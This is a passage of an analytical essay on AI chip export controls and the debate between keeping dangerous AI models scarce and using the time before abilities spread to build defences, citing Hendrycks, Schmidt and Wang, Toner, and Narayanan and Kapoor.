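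The limit is equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very little for training a frontier model. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100 hours, so 750 chips would need

246,000,000 / 750 = 328,000 hours

or about 37 years. For running a model it is a lot. The same number of H200s makes up 93 eight-chip machines, enough for about 2,800 agents at the rate of 30 per machine used earlier. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could apparently rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below it in each. That would be a bad way to train a model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but copies of a finished model can run perfectly well in different places.

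Chip controls therefore restrict who can rebuild a frontier model much more than who can use a published one. Because they apply by nationality, a criminal in Ohio can rent a machine as easily as before, unless American hosts start checking their customers for other reasons. The controls also don't limit the use of models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

Export controls have a mixed record even against Chinese developers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power but points out that they did not stop DeepSeek from producing competitive models. The think tank FDD (2025) defends them with the more modest aim of delaying China and raising its costs. If Kratsios was right about Thailand, Moonshot got the chips but had to go abroad and take legal risks to do it, which supports both views.

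Restrictions that delay access can also encourage the affected country to develop its own technology. Stout cites a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China. Imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. This study is better evidence than the product counts from the crypto wars that restrictions move supply abroad, because it follows the firms that lost access. However, it concerns physical goods, and more patents don't necessarily lead to competitive products.

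### Keep dangerous models scarce, or prepare for them?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case for keeping the most dangerous models scarce. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They compare keeping these models scarce to keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. They argue that governments should track advanced chips and stop smuggling, companies should protect their weights from theft, and hosted models should have safeguards against misuse.

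Their argument depends on how much damage a small group could do. If a model could help a few people start a pandemic, even one user in a million trying to do so would be too many. They also think that rival governments could cooperate on this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, because no government wants terrorists to have such a model.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that it gets cheaper over time to build a model with any given ability, so governments trying to keep that ability scarce permanently would have to monitor more and more people using increasingly ordinary computers. She proposes using the time between the first model with an ability and the ability's general spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences.

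In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that keeping models scarce would concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile, because everyone would be unprepared when a control failed. They also doubt that a model can reliably recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster. An email provider, however, can see that the sender is new and has written to a million people, and defences based on such signs work whichever model the fraudster used.

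For email fraud this is convincing. It is less so where defence is slow or expensive. If an ability takes *L* months to spread and the defence takes *D* months to reach the people who need it, the buffer is long enough only when

D ≤ L

Recent estimates put open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. Many programmers were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j months after the fix was released. A vaccine would take longer than a software patch, and many people might refuse it. So a supporter of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that Toner's buffer will often be too short unless governments lengthen it with the chip controls and security measures those three recommend.

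Toner can accept much of that, since her plan also benefits from delay, but she rejects relying on scarcity to last. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more strongly, because they think the controls themselves do harm. Their warning about unpreparedness applies best to a government that restricts a model and does nothing else, and less to a release like that of Mythos 5, which Anthropic first gave to selected partners so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good.

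The two camps also make different assumptions about determined users. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang need rules to stop even people who try hard to evade them. That is plausible while the weights are secret and the model needs a rack of chips, because a terrorist group would have to break into a well-guarded company or deceive a hosting provider. It becomes much less plausible once someone publishes a model with the same ability that fits on a home computer. Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor assume this will happen sooner or later. The falling cost of a given ability supports that assumption but doesn't show how soon it will happen, and for the most dangerous abilities a delay of a few years could matter a good deal.

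Advocates of scarcity have to assume that restrictions won't move supply abroad because the few countries able to train frontier models will all restrain their own companies. Their critics assume that at least one country will not. Chinese companies' releases up to Kimi K3 support the critics, but China's draft controls are evidence for the advocates. Beijing may want to protect its lead in open-weight models more than it wants to keep them from terrorists. The controls would reduce the supply of new files whatever the motive, though a change of policy in one ministry could restore it.
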